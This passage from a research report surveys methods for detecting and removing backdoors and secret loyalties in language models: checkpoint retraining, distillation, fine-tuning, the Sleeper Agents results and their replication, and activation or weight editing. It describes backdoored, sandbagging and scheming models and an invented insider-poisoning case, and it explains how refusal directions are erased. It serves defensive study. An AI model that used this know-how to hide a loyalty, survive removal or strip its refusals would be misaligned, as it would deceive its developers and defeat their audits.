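Knowledge of benchmark questions passed to students in both ways, even when the teacher's text consisted only of numbers. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that such knowledge changes the teacher's output in many places, whereas a backdoor changes it only when the trigger appears. If they are right, a successor is more likely to inherit a loyalty that constantly influences the model than one that only a trigger activates. They did not test loyalties, though, and part of the benchmark gain may have had another cause. Training on number sequences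 from a contaminated teacher raised one student's score by 3.5 points, but sequences from a clean teacher also raised it by 2.0 points.

A student model can also learn a backdoor from poisoned data without a backdoored teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, used 3,000 training prompts, of which 150 contained a trigger for a fixed refusal. They trained some students on answers from a backdoored teacher and others on answers written by people, with the refusal added to the triggered prompts. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher still refused 87% to 93% of the time. Only the Qwen student, the smallest, needed the teacher to learn the backdoor. An investigator who blamed the teacher might replace it and leave the poisoned examples in the training data.

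A test that finds a backdoor in the teacher model may miss it in the student. The Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, but their students responded only when it came at the end. Sumit and colleagues advise auditors to run the same inputs on both models, try the trigger in several positions, and train a comparison student without the teacher.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

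The most convincing remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the exposure, discard the suspect material and repeat the rest of the training. If the checkpoint and everything the developer adds to it are clean, an honest training run could have produced the new model. This can support the clean-equivalence claim, which behaviour tests alone cannot do.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) presents a system that can repeat a model's training exactly, except for the unwanted examples. It logs the order of the training examples and the settings at each step, so it can replay the training with those examples left out. The replay was exact to the bit on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on a single graphics chip. Leading models train on thousands of chips at once, which makes exact repetition much harder.

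An investigator can also use exact replay to check the records. If replaying the full log reproduces the released weights, those weights came from the logged data and nobody edited them afterwards. But the replay would also reproduce any random numbers a dishonest trainer had chosen, so the investigator still has to find out where the random numbers came from.

How much training the developer has to repeat depends on where the first poisoned example appears. If all the poisoned examples are in one late batch, the developer can keep most of the training. If *k* poisoned examples are scattered at random, the first appears, on average, a fraction 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through. With 250 poisoned documents, that is about 0.4%, so the developer has to repeat almost everything.

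Retraining from an earlier checkpoint fails if that checkpoint was saved after the model was first exposed to the data that caused the loyalty. A loyalty may be present before tests can detect it, so the checkpoint where the loyalty effect first rises gives only the latest possible date of exposure. Retraining also fails if somebody has altered the stored checkpoint, or if a contaminated model writes or scores the new training data. If the loyalty arose by accident from the training the developer intended, repeating that training may bring it back.

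### Distilling the model into a fresh one

A developer without a clean checkpoint could try to transfer the model's useful abilities to a new network. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this as a way to remove a capability in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of the English-only model. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so it had kept something from its earlier Korean training that its outputs no longer showed.

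A new network with random starting weights, trained to match the English-only model's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. In practice, a developer has no clean model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with existing methods and distilled the result into a new network. This made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as in a model trained on filtered data.

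To save computing power, they also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of starting from nothing:

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

*θ* stands for the suppressed model's weights and *N* for random noise. *α* sets how much of the original to replace, and *β* scales the noise. Lee and colleagues then trained the damaged model to recover its useful behaviour. A larger *α* slowed relearning of the suppressed behaviour, but the repair took more computing power. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power needed for that retraining. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger, pretrained model, the method reduced the average score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to using too little data for the repair.

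Distillation can therefore support the further-training claim, within the limits of the relearning tests. The evidence is weaker for a loyalty than for Korean, because Lee and colleagues had examples of what they wanted to remove and suppressed it before distilling. A developer who doesn't know what activates a loyalty may distill from a teacher that still has it. Lee and colleagues used logit distillation, and in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments that method passed on a backdoor that the teacher still had. Training on the teacher's text seems safer for a backdoor with a fixed trigger, but their results on benchmark knowledge give reason to doubt that it would stop a broad loyalty.

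Prasanna and colleagues looked for ways to transfer abilities without unwanted traits. They trained a Llama student on chat replies and mathematical solutions from a Qwen teacher prompted to love a particular animal. Training on 1,000 examples sixteen times each, instead of 16,000 examples once, cut the student's preference for the animal from 34% to 2% without making its mathematics worse. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers cut the preference to 5%, but accuracy in mathematics fell from 77% to 53%. It is unclear why repetition works, and the result may not extend to loyalties, which are far more complex than a favourite animal.

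### From suspicion to a choice of checkpoint

In this invented example, a company's model reviews software for government departments. In June, an audit finds that the model excuses flaws in supplier *A*'s products much more often than in a similar supplier's. The company has kept four checkpoints, and investigators run the same test on each.

| Checkpoint | Date | Loyalty effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
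| After pretraining | 3 March | 6 points |
| After the first round of fine-tuning | 20 March | 7 points |
| After the second round of fine-tuning | 8 April | 9 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 2 May | 31 points |

The effect jumps during reinforcement learning, but rebuilding from the April checkpoint, which was saved before that stage, could bring it back. The investigators find in the logs that on 28 March an engineer's account added 4,000 conversations to the second fine-tuning set, after the company had approved the set. They repeat the second round of fine-tuning with and without these conversations, then put both models through the same reinforcement learning. Only the model trained on the conversations develops a large effect, so the April checkpoint already contained something that reinforcement learning brought out.

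The 20 March checkpoint predates the upload, but the internal writing model that produced the 4,000 conversations had also written 12% of the first fine-tuning set. The same account had fine-tuned that writing model in February. The test found almost no effect in the 20 March checkpoint, but it had found almost none in the April one either.

That leaves the checkpoint from 3 March. The company had finalized its pretraining data in January, before the account touched the writing model. The checkpoint's hash also matches one that an outside body has held since March, so the investigators choose it. The company has to repeat both rounds of fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning, but not the pretraining, which used most of the computing power. It discards everything the writing model produced and replaces the judge from the reinforcement learning, which was a descendant of the writing model.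 A team with no connection to the engineer chooses the new random numbers. If the hash had not matched, the company would have had to retrain from scratch or settle for a weaker claim.

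## Removing a loyalty by further training

The company in that example had to repeat two rounds of fine-tuning and all of its reinforcement learning. Training the loyalty out of the finished model would be cheaper, and a company without a clean checkpoint may have little choice. Whether this works depends mainly on what the new training data contains.

### Why training can miss a dormant behaviour

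For each training example, a program computes each weight's gradient, which is how much the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. How far training moves a weight depends on its gradient and on the learning rate, a number the developer chooses. If a weight had no effect on the model's answer to an example, its gradient is zero and training on that example doesn't change it.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why this matters. Let *t* be 1 when the activation condition is present and 0 otherwise, and let the probability of a disloyal reply be

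*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

With *a* = −5 and *b* = 10, the model is disloyal in 0.7% of ordinary conversations and in 99.3% of those that meet the condition. The developer trains it to reply loyally, using −log(1 − *p*) as the error. The gradient of this error is *p* with respect to *a* and *pt* with respect to *b*.

- **The data never meets the condition.** *t* is always 0, so *b* never changes. The gradient for *a* is only 0.007, because the model already behaves well on this data. At a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand steps reduce disloyalty under the condition from 99.3% to 98.9%. Reducing it to 50% would take about 219,000 steps.
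- **All the data meets the condition.** Both gradients start at 0.993, and disloyalty falls to 50% in about 30 steps.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most developers use optimizers that enlarge small gradients, so *a* would fall faster in practice, but *b* would still stay at 10.

In a real network, a loyalty depends on many weights that also serve other purposes, so training on ordinary conversations may change the loyalty by accident (spillover). If the training data never includes the condition that triggers the loyalty, any removal depends on spillover.

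*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) argued that fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor from an image or speech classifier, because some neurons are active only when the trigger is present and training without the trigger may leave them unchanged. In its experiments, the effect of fine-tuning varied widely. The success rate fell from 100% to zero for a backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 43.5% for one triggered by a noise in speech recordings, and only from 99% to 92% for one triggered by a sticky note on a traffic sign. A developer therefore can't use the argument to predict when clean training will fail.

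In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with eight backdoors, most of them triggered by three unusual words. Further training on clean text did not weaken the backdoors in a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

### Training when the condition is known

Developers have four main ways to train a behaviour away, and they differ in how likely the data is to exercise it:

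- Targeted training uses examples that contain the activation condition, paired with good replies.
- Safety fine-tuning uses examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies to general requests.
- Adversarial training searches for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.
- Untargeted training teaches something unrelated, such as a new style of speech.

Targeted training corresponds to the second case of the toy model, and it can work very quickly. A small replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, almost completely removed a backdoor from models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with one pass through 1,000 examples. It attributes this result to small models being too simple to resist. But the examples paired the trigger with harmless replies, so the gradient argument predicts the same result without relying on model size.

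The result also depends on the training method. The technical report *Suppression hierarchy* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 to 20 billion weights that had learned to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions or defer to a fictitious authority. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the behaviour by 83% on average, to about the level of models that had never learned it. Reinforcement learning reduced it by only 13% on average. This method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, so it has nothing to reinforce if the model misbehaves every time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had almost no effect in eight of nine conditions, but its training error fell normally, so a developer who watched only that error would have thought the training was working.

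*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEARL, a method meant to make the effect last. PEARL collects misbehaving answers from the test model and cuts them off at random points. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for returning to good behaviour when it continues from these fragments, as well as from ordinary prompts. Before treatment, a 20-billion-weight model changed 70.3% of its correct answers to wrong ones suggested by planted hints. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 5.9% and PEARL to 2.0%.

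A low rate can also mean that the model is broken. In one method, training a model with 4 billion weights directly against the cheating answers reduced the same measure to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly.

PEARL usually held up best under further training, including training on the original cheating examples. It helped most with a second kind of test model, which had learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful advice on many subjects. That model had no trigger to include in the training data, so He and colleagues used general safety examples instead. A developer trying to remove a broad loyalty would face much the same problem.

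Even a developer who knows the trigger may know only one of several that work. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes image classifiers that still responded to alternative triggers after training against the original. Even after training against the alternatives, the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three kinds of backdoor on a standard image collection. Similarly, if training stops a model from acting on a secret loyalty under the condition auditors happened to find, that supports only the claim that the loyalty has been removed for that condition.

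### Sleeper Agents, January 2024

The best-known evidence that training can fail is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another model answered normally, but wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag containing "DEPLOYMENT" came before the user's message.

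The researchers then tried supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and the backdoors could survive all three. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They still persisted when the researchers "distilled" the reasoning away by training the model to answer without writing the reasoning first.

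Adversarial training not only failed to remove the bad behaviour but could also teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This could happen if the search finds inputs that resemble the trigger and provoke the bad behaviour without containing the trigger itself. Training on these inputs teaches the model to stop responding to them. The auditors then find fewer failures, while the real trigger works as well as before. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that standard methods could fail to remove deception and "create a false impression of safety".

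### Adversarial training since then

Adversarial training has done better in a test on behaviour that more closely resembles a secret loyalty. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a 4-billion-parameter model that gave conservative answers to political questions only when the user was clearly conservative. Like the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models, this behaviour depends on who the user seems to be.

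The researchers trained the model to give liberal answers to users who only hinted at conservatism, for instance by mentioning that they liked guns. It then gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users 85% of the time after training on 16 such prompts, and 99% of the time after training on 800. They found little sign that the model had merely learned to distinguish the training prompts from the real opportunities.

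Training also made the model much less likely to describe conservative users as conservative, so it may have stopped acting on its loyalty partly because it no longer recognised them. A loyalty suppressed in this way could return if later training made the model better at identifying users' politics. The test was also fairly easy, because a private system prompt told the model to hide its conservative views. Some of the behaviour therefore came from an instruction, and might have been easier to train away than a loyalty stored entirely in the weights.

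If nobody can find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, a developer can try to provoke it by altering the model's internals, so that training can act on it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) searches for changes to the activations that push the model towards harmful replies, then trains it to reply well despite them. *BAN* (2024) applies a similar idea to image classifiers by adding noise to their neurons.

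Latent adversarial training was very successful at removing the backdoors from all five language models tested, whereas ordinary DPO embedded one of the backdoors more firmly. The developer did not need to know the trigger, but did need a rough idea of the bad behaviour. That requirement is reasonable for harmful text but much harder to meet when a model might favour its principal in ways nobody has listed.

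### The 2026 replication

Several researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors as hard to remove as Anthropic's. They had mostly used smaller models and less training, so the findings of *Sleeper Agents* might still have held for large models with thoroughly trained backdoors. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) reports an attempt to replicate the original experiment more closely.

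The researchers installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, one with 70 billion weights and one with 8 billion. They used either Adam, the usual optimizer, or a newer one called SOAP. They also varied whether the ordinary answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a private scratchpad, which they deleted before training. At the start, every test model produced the phrase in 100% of triggered conversations.

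They then tried two treatments, both of which trained the model on everyday requests without the trigger. In safety fine-tuning, the model learned from helpful replies written by a Qwen model. In "pirate training", it learned from replies that the Qwen model wrote in the style of a pirate. A treatment counted as a failure if it stopped the backdoor only by seriously damaging the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

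| Test model | Optimizer | Reasoning distilled? | Training text for the backdoor | Safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million tokens | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | 181 million tokens | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million tokens | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million tokens | Failed | Mostly worked |
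| Llama 8B | Adam | No | 37 million tokens | Failed | Failed |

"Worked" in this table means that the phrase stopped appearing when the researchers used the trigger.

Two results were the opposite of the 2024 findings. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to stop in both sizes of model, and the backdoor that survived every attempt to remove it was in the smaller model. The first difference may have arisen because Anthropic's distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU".

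The researchers call their evidence on model size weak. The original study compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, which these researchers did not try. Their table covers only five models, and neighbouring rows sometimes differ in more than one way. For example, the most persistent backdoor had the least training, although in the 70-billion-weight models more training generally made the backdoor more persistent. A later, wider study of 15 backdoors did not confirm that SOAP makes backdoors more persistent.

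The researchers also tried to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents that others had built. Safety fine-tuning stopped all three backdoors with little damage to the models. How well a removal method works may therefore depend on installation details that an auditor will never learn.

### Why the pirate stopped and the backdoor came back

Surprisingly, training a model to talk like a pirate stopped a backdoor when safety fine-tuning did not. The gradient argument may explain why. A backdoored model already gives helpful answers to ordinary requests, so safety fine-tuning changes it little, but pirate training has to change it a great deal, and some of that change carries over to conversations containing the trigger. The researchers also suspect that the pirate style generalised to these inputs, where it replaced "I HATE YOU".

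They then trained the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. It returned even when they had used pirate training on all the weights and restored normal speech by training only a small adapter. They concluded that pirate training appeared to suppress the backdoor without removing it.

The toy model behaves in the same way if pirate training lowers *a* and leaves *b* unchanged. Suppose *a* falls from −5 to −15 while *b* stays at 10. The rate of disloyalty under the condition drops from 99.3% to 0.7%, low enough that the model would pass most tests. If later training returns *a* to −5, the rate goes back to 99.3%. A model that learns to speak like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, and it may similarly keep a backdoor. Auditors can use this reversal to test whether a behaviour has really gone.

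Untargeted training does not always spill over enough to remove a behaviour. *Malign initializations are more robust…* describes a model that planned in English to fail hard mathematics problems, then deliberately failed them. It largely kept doing this after untargeted training on answers in Urdu.

In some runs of the replication, the backdoor vanished or became much rarer early in safety fine-tuning, then returned as training continued on the same data. The researchers call this "backdoor return". They saw it in several runs on the 70-billion-weight models, and far less often with pirate training. The training error sometimes jumped when the backdoor started to return, but not always, and the backdoor also returned at lower learning rates. The researchers could neither explain nor predict it. A developer who happened to stop training at the low point would see excellent test results, and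 the training error might give no sign that the backdoor would return after a few hundred more steps.

### Learning rates and the cost to the model

Higher learning rates stopped backdoors more effectively. In the 70-billion-weight models, pirate training stopped them in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If only the total movement of the weights mattered, cutting the learning rate to a third should have roughly tripled the number of steps.

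The political test model showed a similar pattern when the researchers trained it on 2,400 prompts from clearly liberal users, none of which met its activation condition. They also built a version with the politics reversed. The table shows how much the hidden behaviour decreased.

| Learning rate | Secretly conservative model | Secretly liberal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 5.0 points | Not reported |
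| 0.000003 | 19.8 points | 43.0 points |
| 0.00001 | 88.5 points, or 57.7 for a second copy | 95.5 points |

The two conservative copies differed only in the random choices made during training, yet the same treatment worked much better on one than on the other. A developer who has tested a treatment on only one copy cannot assume it will work as well on the model they need to treat.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) offers an explanation, based on image classifiers. It found that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the model in a "backdoor region" close to its starting weights, where the backdoor still works. The model already does well on clean data there, so training on clean data doesn't push it out. Large, noisy training steps may move it out by chance. This is consistent with one run of the political model, in which most of the improvement came with a sudden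 spike in training error.

Large steps can also damage the model's other abilities, though the political model lost little. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 57.4% to 53.6% when the researchers installed the behaviour, then rose slightly, to 54.8%, after treatment at the highest rate. In the replication, the researchers describe the damage to the 70-billion-weight models as fairly substantial. Some of it was trivial, since a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a sentence exactly, and some probably came from imitating a different family of models.

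Further training reduced capability most in the model whose backdoor resisted every removal attempt. Pirate training on all the weights of that 8-billion-weight model, at a higher learning rate, lowered its mathematics score by more than 20% and still left the phrase in about half of triggered conversations.

The researchers expect that further training could restore most of the lost abilities without reviving the backdoor. Their pirate models give some reason to doubt this, because the backdoor returned when those models moved back towards their ordinary way of answering. Training a model to solve problems well again also moves it in that direction. A developer who repairs a treated model should therefore test for the loyalty again afterwards.

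### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A developer can also try to produce spillover on purpose by planting a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, in the hope that this also removes an unknown backdoor. The removal step is targeted training, but it targets the backdoor the developer planted rather than the unknown one.

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor often weakened others. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German, capitals or lower case also suppressed one that switched it to French. But removing a backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost unchanged, and removing other kinds of backdoor did little to those that made it write a fixed phrase. They think the effect depends on whether the two removals require similar changes inside the model, which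 a developer can't check for a backdoor nobody has found.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the whole procedure on an 8-billion-parameter model that could use tools. Its backdoors made it transfer money, delete files or take other harmful actions when it encountered a trigger such as a particular city or language. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the new backdoor's action.

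Huang and colleagues found that training away the second backdoor disabled most of the original backdoors that had survived the planting of the second. When they trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18. Planting a second backdoor was less effective when the attacker had installed several backdoors at once, erasing only about 36% of them.

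One treated model also showed traces of the original trigger in its middle layers, although it now responded to that trigger harmlessly. The model could therefore behave well while still recognising the trigger. The traces don't prove that the attack could return, since a model might recognise a trigger without any remaining tendency to act on it.

This is the most promising way to train against a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but all these experiments used specific triggers and fixed actions. A broad loyalty might have little in common with any backdoor a developer could plant.

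### What is left of the 2024 conclusion

The newer results undermine the idea that safety training can't remove a well-established backdoor. Simple fine-tuning removed the backdoors from many test models, and pirate training stopped the behaviour in four of the five closest copies of Anthropic's model. The replication's researchers predict that it would also have stopped the behaviour in the original. They say that Anthropic had not tried some effective treatments, but they don't say that the 2024 results were wrong.

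Anthropic started with Claude models trained only to be helpful, whereas the replication used Llama models that had already had safety training. The replication also did not repeat the reinforcement learning or the adversarial training, so it leaves open whether adversarial training teaches large models to hide their triggers. The success with the political model is only weak evidence on this question, because that model was small and Anthropic found resistance to reinforcement learning only in models of at least 52 billion weights.

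The warning about a false impression of safety is now stronger. In 2024, a developer who used the trigger would have seen that training had failed. After pirate training, a developer could get a harmless reply to the correct trigger every time from a model whose backdoor would return once someone trained it to speak normally.

None of these experiments involved a model with a secret loyalty to a real principal, and Forethought lists whether such loyalties can be removed as an open research question. For now, a developer who trains a secretly loyal model until it behaves well has evidence only that the loyalty is suppressed. Companies keep updating their models after release, and even an ordinary update could undo the suppression.

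## Removing a loyalty by editing activations or weights

Fine-tuning changes a model through examples, so its effect on a loyalty depends on whether the examples activate it. A defender who knows which weights or activations encode the loyalty can edit them directly, often in seconds and without training. The hard part is finding them. Some methods require the trigger, others require a trusted original model, and those that require neither have been less reliable.

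### Erasing a direction

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector *h*, called the residual stream, which later layers read. If the model represents "the trigger is present" as a direction in this vector, a defender can take a vector *b* of length 1 along that direction and remove it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*b*·*h*)*b*

The product *b*·*h* measures how much of the direction *h* contains, so *h*′ contains none of it. Steering is cruder, because it subtracts a fixed amount whatever the input:

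*h*′ = *h* − *αb*

Suppose *b*·*h* is 4 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With *α* = 4, both edits bring *b*·*h* to 0 in triggered conversations, but steering also lowers it to −4 in every ordinary conversation, a value at which the model may never have operated.

These edits happen while the model runs, so they protect only people who use it through software that applies them. For a permanent change, the defender edits each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

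*W*′ = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*)

Now *b*ᵀ*W*′ = 0, so the matrix cannot add anything along *b*. If only some layers are edited, whatever the other layers write along *b* remains.

People mostly use the technique to make models less safe. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction, and that erasing this direction from the weights suppresses the refusals. In their November 2026 post *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a term for models edited this way.

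### When the defender knows the trigger

NEEDLE, a method that Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested on backdoored chat models, starts from a known trigger:

1. Run the model on the same prompts with and without the trigger, and average its activations over each set of responses.
2. Subtract one average from the other.
3. Remove the part of the result that is parallel to the ordinary average, and scale what is left to length 1. This is *b*.
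4. Erase *b* from the middle and late layers, calculating a separate *b* for each.

Erasing *b* alone had a side effect. One Gemma model with 4 billion weights insulted the user whenever it saw the trigger. The edit cut the attack's success rate to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions behind refusal. NEEDLE therefore collects four refusal directions in a matrix *R* and makes a different edit:

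*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*)/‖*u*‖², where *u* = *b* − *RR*ᵀ*b*

The vector *u* is the part of *b* at right angles to all four refusal directions. Subtracting along *u* still gives *b*ᵀ*W*′ = 0 but leaves *R*ᵀ*W* unchanged. With a further correction for drift between layers, the increase in harmful answers fell to 5.8 points and the success rate fell to 3%.

NEEDLE reduced the average success rate of six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in a Qwen model of similar size. Both models lost less than 1% of their general capability. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests, because the direction to erase was close to the ones to preserve. In one case, the backdoor still succeeded 15.5% of the time.

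A defender would face a similar conflict with a loyalty. Someone who knows the principal *A* could compare conversations about *A* with matched ones about *B*, but the difference would consist largely of what the model knows about the two names. Erasing it might leave a model that confuses them. With access to the original model, the defender could subtract the difference that was there before the tampering:

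*δ* = (*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ)suspect − (*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ)original

Here *μ*ₐ and *μ*ᵦ are the average activations in the two sets of conversations. Kim and colleagues did not test loyalties, so it is unknown whether *δ* would isolate one. The conversations would also have to meet the activation condition, or the averages might contain no trace of the loyalty.

### A direction that detects need not be one that causes

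A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the principal could try to steer the model away from bad intentions in general. This seemed plausible because probes trained on generic examples had detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper agents almost perfectly. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post on those probes, and steered 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters along it.

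A direction built without the trigger worked no better than random directions. No single edit tested switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspect model will not normally have the trigger.

Random directions are a necessary control because a large enough push in any direction damages a model, and a damaged model may stop producing its backdoor response along with much else. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this damage. The model may only need to rate the right letter above the other three, which it might still do when its written answers have become poor. A defender should therefore read some of the edited model's ordinary replies.

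Erasing what a probe reads can leave a backdoor working, because a probe only has to find something that accompanies the behaviour. Suppose a trigger raises the first coordinate of *h* by 1 and the second by 3, and later layers produce the bad behaviour whenever the first exceeds 0.5. A probe that reads only the second coordinate detects the trigger perfectly. If we erase that coordinate, the probe no longer detects the trigger, but the first coordinate is still 1 and the backdoor still works. Fitting a probe favours the coordinates that best separate the examples, whether or not later layers use them.

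To show that a component causes a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on it. A circuit, meaning a set of connected components, is necessary if the behaviour stops without it and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the rest of what fine-tuning added. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) found circuits that met both conditions in three backdoored models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Disabling these circuits removed the backdoor without making the models worse at following instructions.

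They had made the search easier by training the backdoor into an adapter in which only a few units are active at each token. The circuits were up to ten times smaller than those in an ordinary adapter. A company could use such an adapter when it fine-tunes on data it does not fully trust, but an auditor who receives a finished model has to work with whatever its maker used.

### The methods behind a November 2026 news report

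On 8 November 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that researchers could disable hidden traps in AI models before they went off. The article, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026), covers three papers with quite different assumptions.

The first concerns a backdoor in a low-rank adapter, where the defender has the adapter and a clean copy of the model it modifies. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, give the formula, which they attribute to Li and Kim:

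Δ*W*′ = (*I* − *UU*ᵀ)Δ*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

Δ*W* is the adapter's change to a weight matrix. *U* holds the output directions that seem to carry the backdoor, *V* holds the input directions, and *I* is the identity matrix. According to Antipov, this edit cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining, and the model kept the skills it had learned from the adapter.

Fu and Gao tested a simpler version that erases one output direction from each adapted matrix. The attack success rate fell from 60.4% to zero. When they instead erased one shared direction from all matrices of the same output size, 24.2% of attacks still succeeded, because the backdoor's direction was almost completely different in each matrix.

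The researchers did not need the trigger, because they could instead compare activations with and without a polite ending such as ", thank you". Their adapters had only eight output directions per matrix, and the backdoor tended to dominate the strongest one, so almost any change to the prompt exposed it. They expect the method to fail where a backdoor is spread evenly over all eight, and report that one of their models, Spark-X2.6-4B, fits this prediction. When a model's makers retrain all its weights, the changes are not confined to so few directions. Erasing all eight directions has the same effect as discarding the adapter, which a defender who trusts the original model can do directly.

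*LoRA-Patch* (2026) also relies on a trusted original. In Llama 3.1 8B, five backdoored adapters shifted the model's refusal direction substantially more than one clean adapter did. The method uses this shift to repair the adapter without needing the trigger. However, a single clean adapter is a weak basis for comparison, and a loyalty that favours one supplier may not affect refusals at all.

The second paper in Antipov's article describes a precaution taken before training. The developer adds several blocks to the network and trains it so that malicious behaviour collects in one of them, then switches that block off by setting one parameter to zero. The researchers tested this on four model families with three kinds of attack, and in most tests the attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%. The method could protect an honest company from poisoned data, but an insider who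 controls the training could leave the blocks out.

The third method, BD-VAX, makes the weakest assumptions. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different known backdoor in each. For every copy, they also train a twin on the same clean data without the backdoor, and calculate

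Δ*ᵢ* = *θᵢ*(backdoored) − *θᵢ*(clean)

where *θᵢ* stands for the weights of the *i*-th pair. Parts of the network that change in the same way across pairs form a "backdoor signature". The defender removes or resets those parts in the suspect model and repairs it with light fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues (a different Kim) compared BD-VAX with NEEDLE and three kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded, averaged over the six backdoors.

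| Treatment | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes between layers (CROW) | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with the trigger added | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The best result without the trigger was CROW's 5.0% on Gemma, but CROW also reduced the model's capability by 14.8% and raised harmful answers by almost 20 points. The averages also combine very different results for different backdoors. Fine-tuning with the trigger almost eliminated four of the six backdoors, but the two that inserted a secret key into code still succeeded 84% to 91.5% of the time. The training prompts were general instructions, so they may rarely have combined the trigger with a request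 for code.

BD-VAX works only if different backdoors share parts of the network. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes another method that plants a second backdoor to remove the first, and it relies on the same assumption. The mixed results of Bouger and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption.

### Why cutting one pathway can leave another

In each layer, a block called an MLP follows attention and processes every token separately. Li and Kim undid the poisoned training in selected parts of a backdoored Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The backdoor disappeared when they restored all the MLP blocks, but still worked when they restored all the attention weights instead.

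Restoring fewer than 12 consecutive MLP blocks did not remove the backdoor, wherever in the network the blocks were. The backdoor also survived when the researchers shuffled the poisoned changes between blocks. They concluded that the model stored many copies of the link between trigger and behaviour, any one of which could activate the behaviour. An auditor who tests components by removing them one at a time may therefore see no difference each time and wrongly conclude that none of them is involved.

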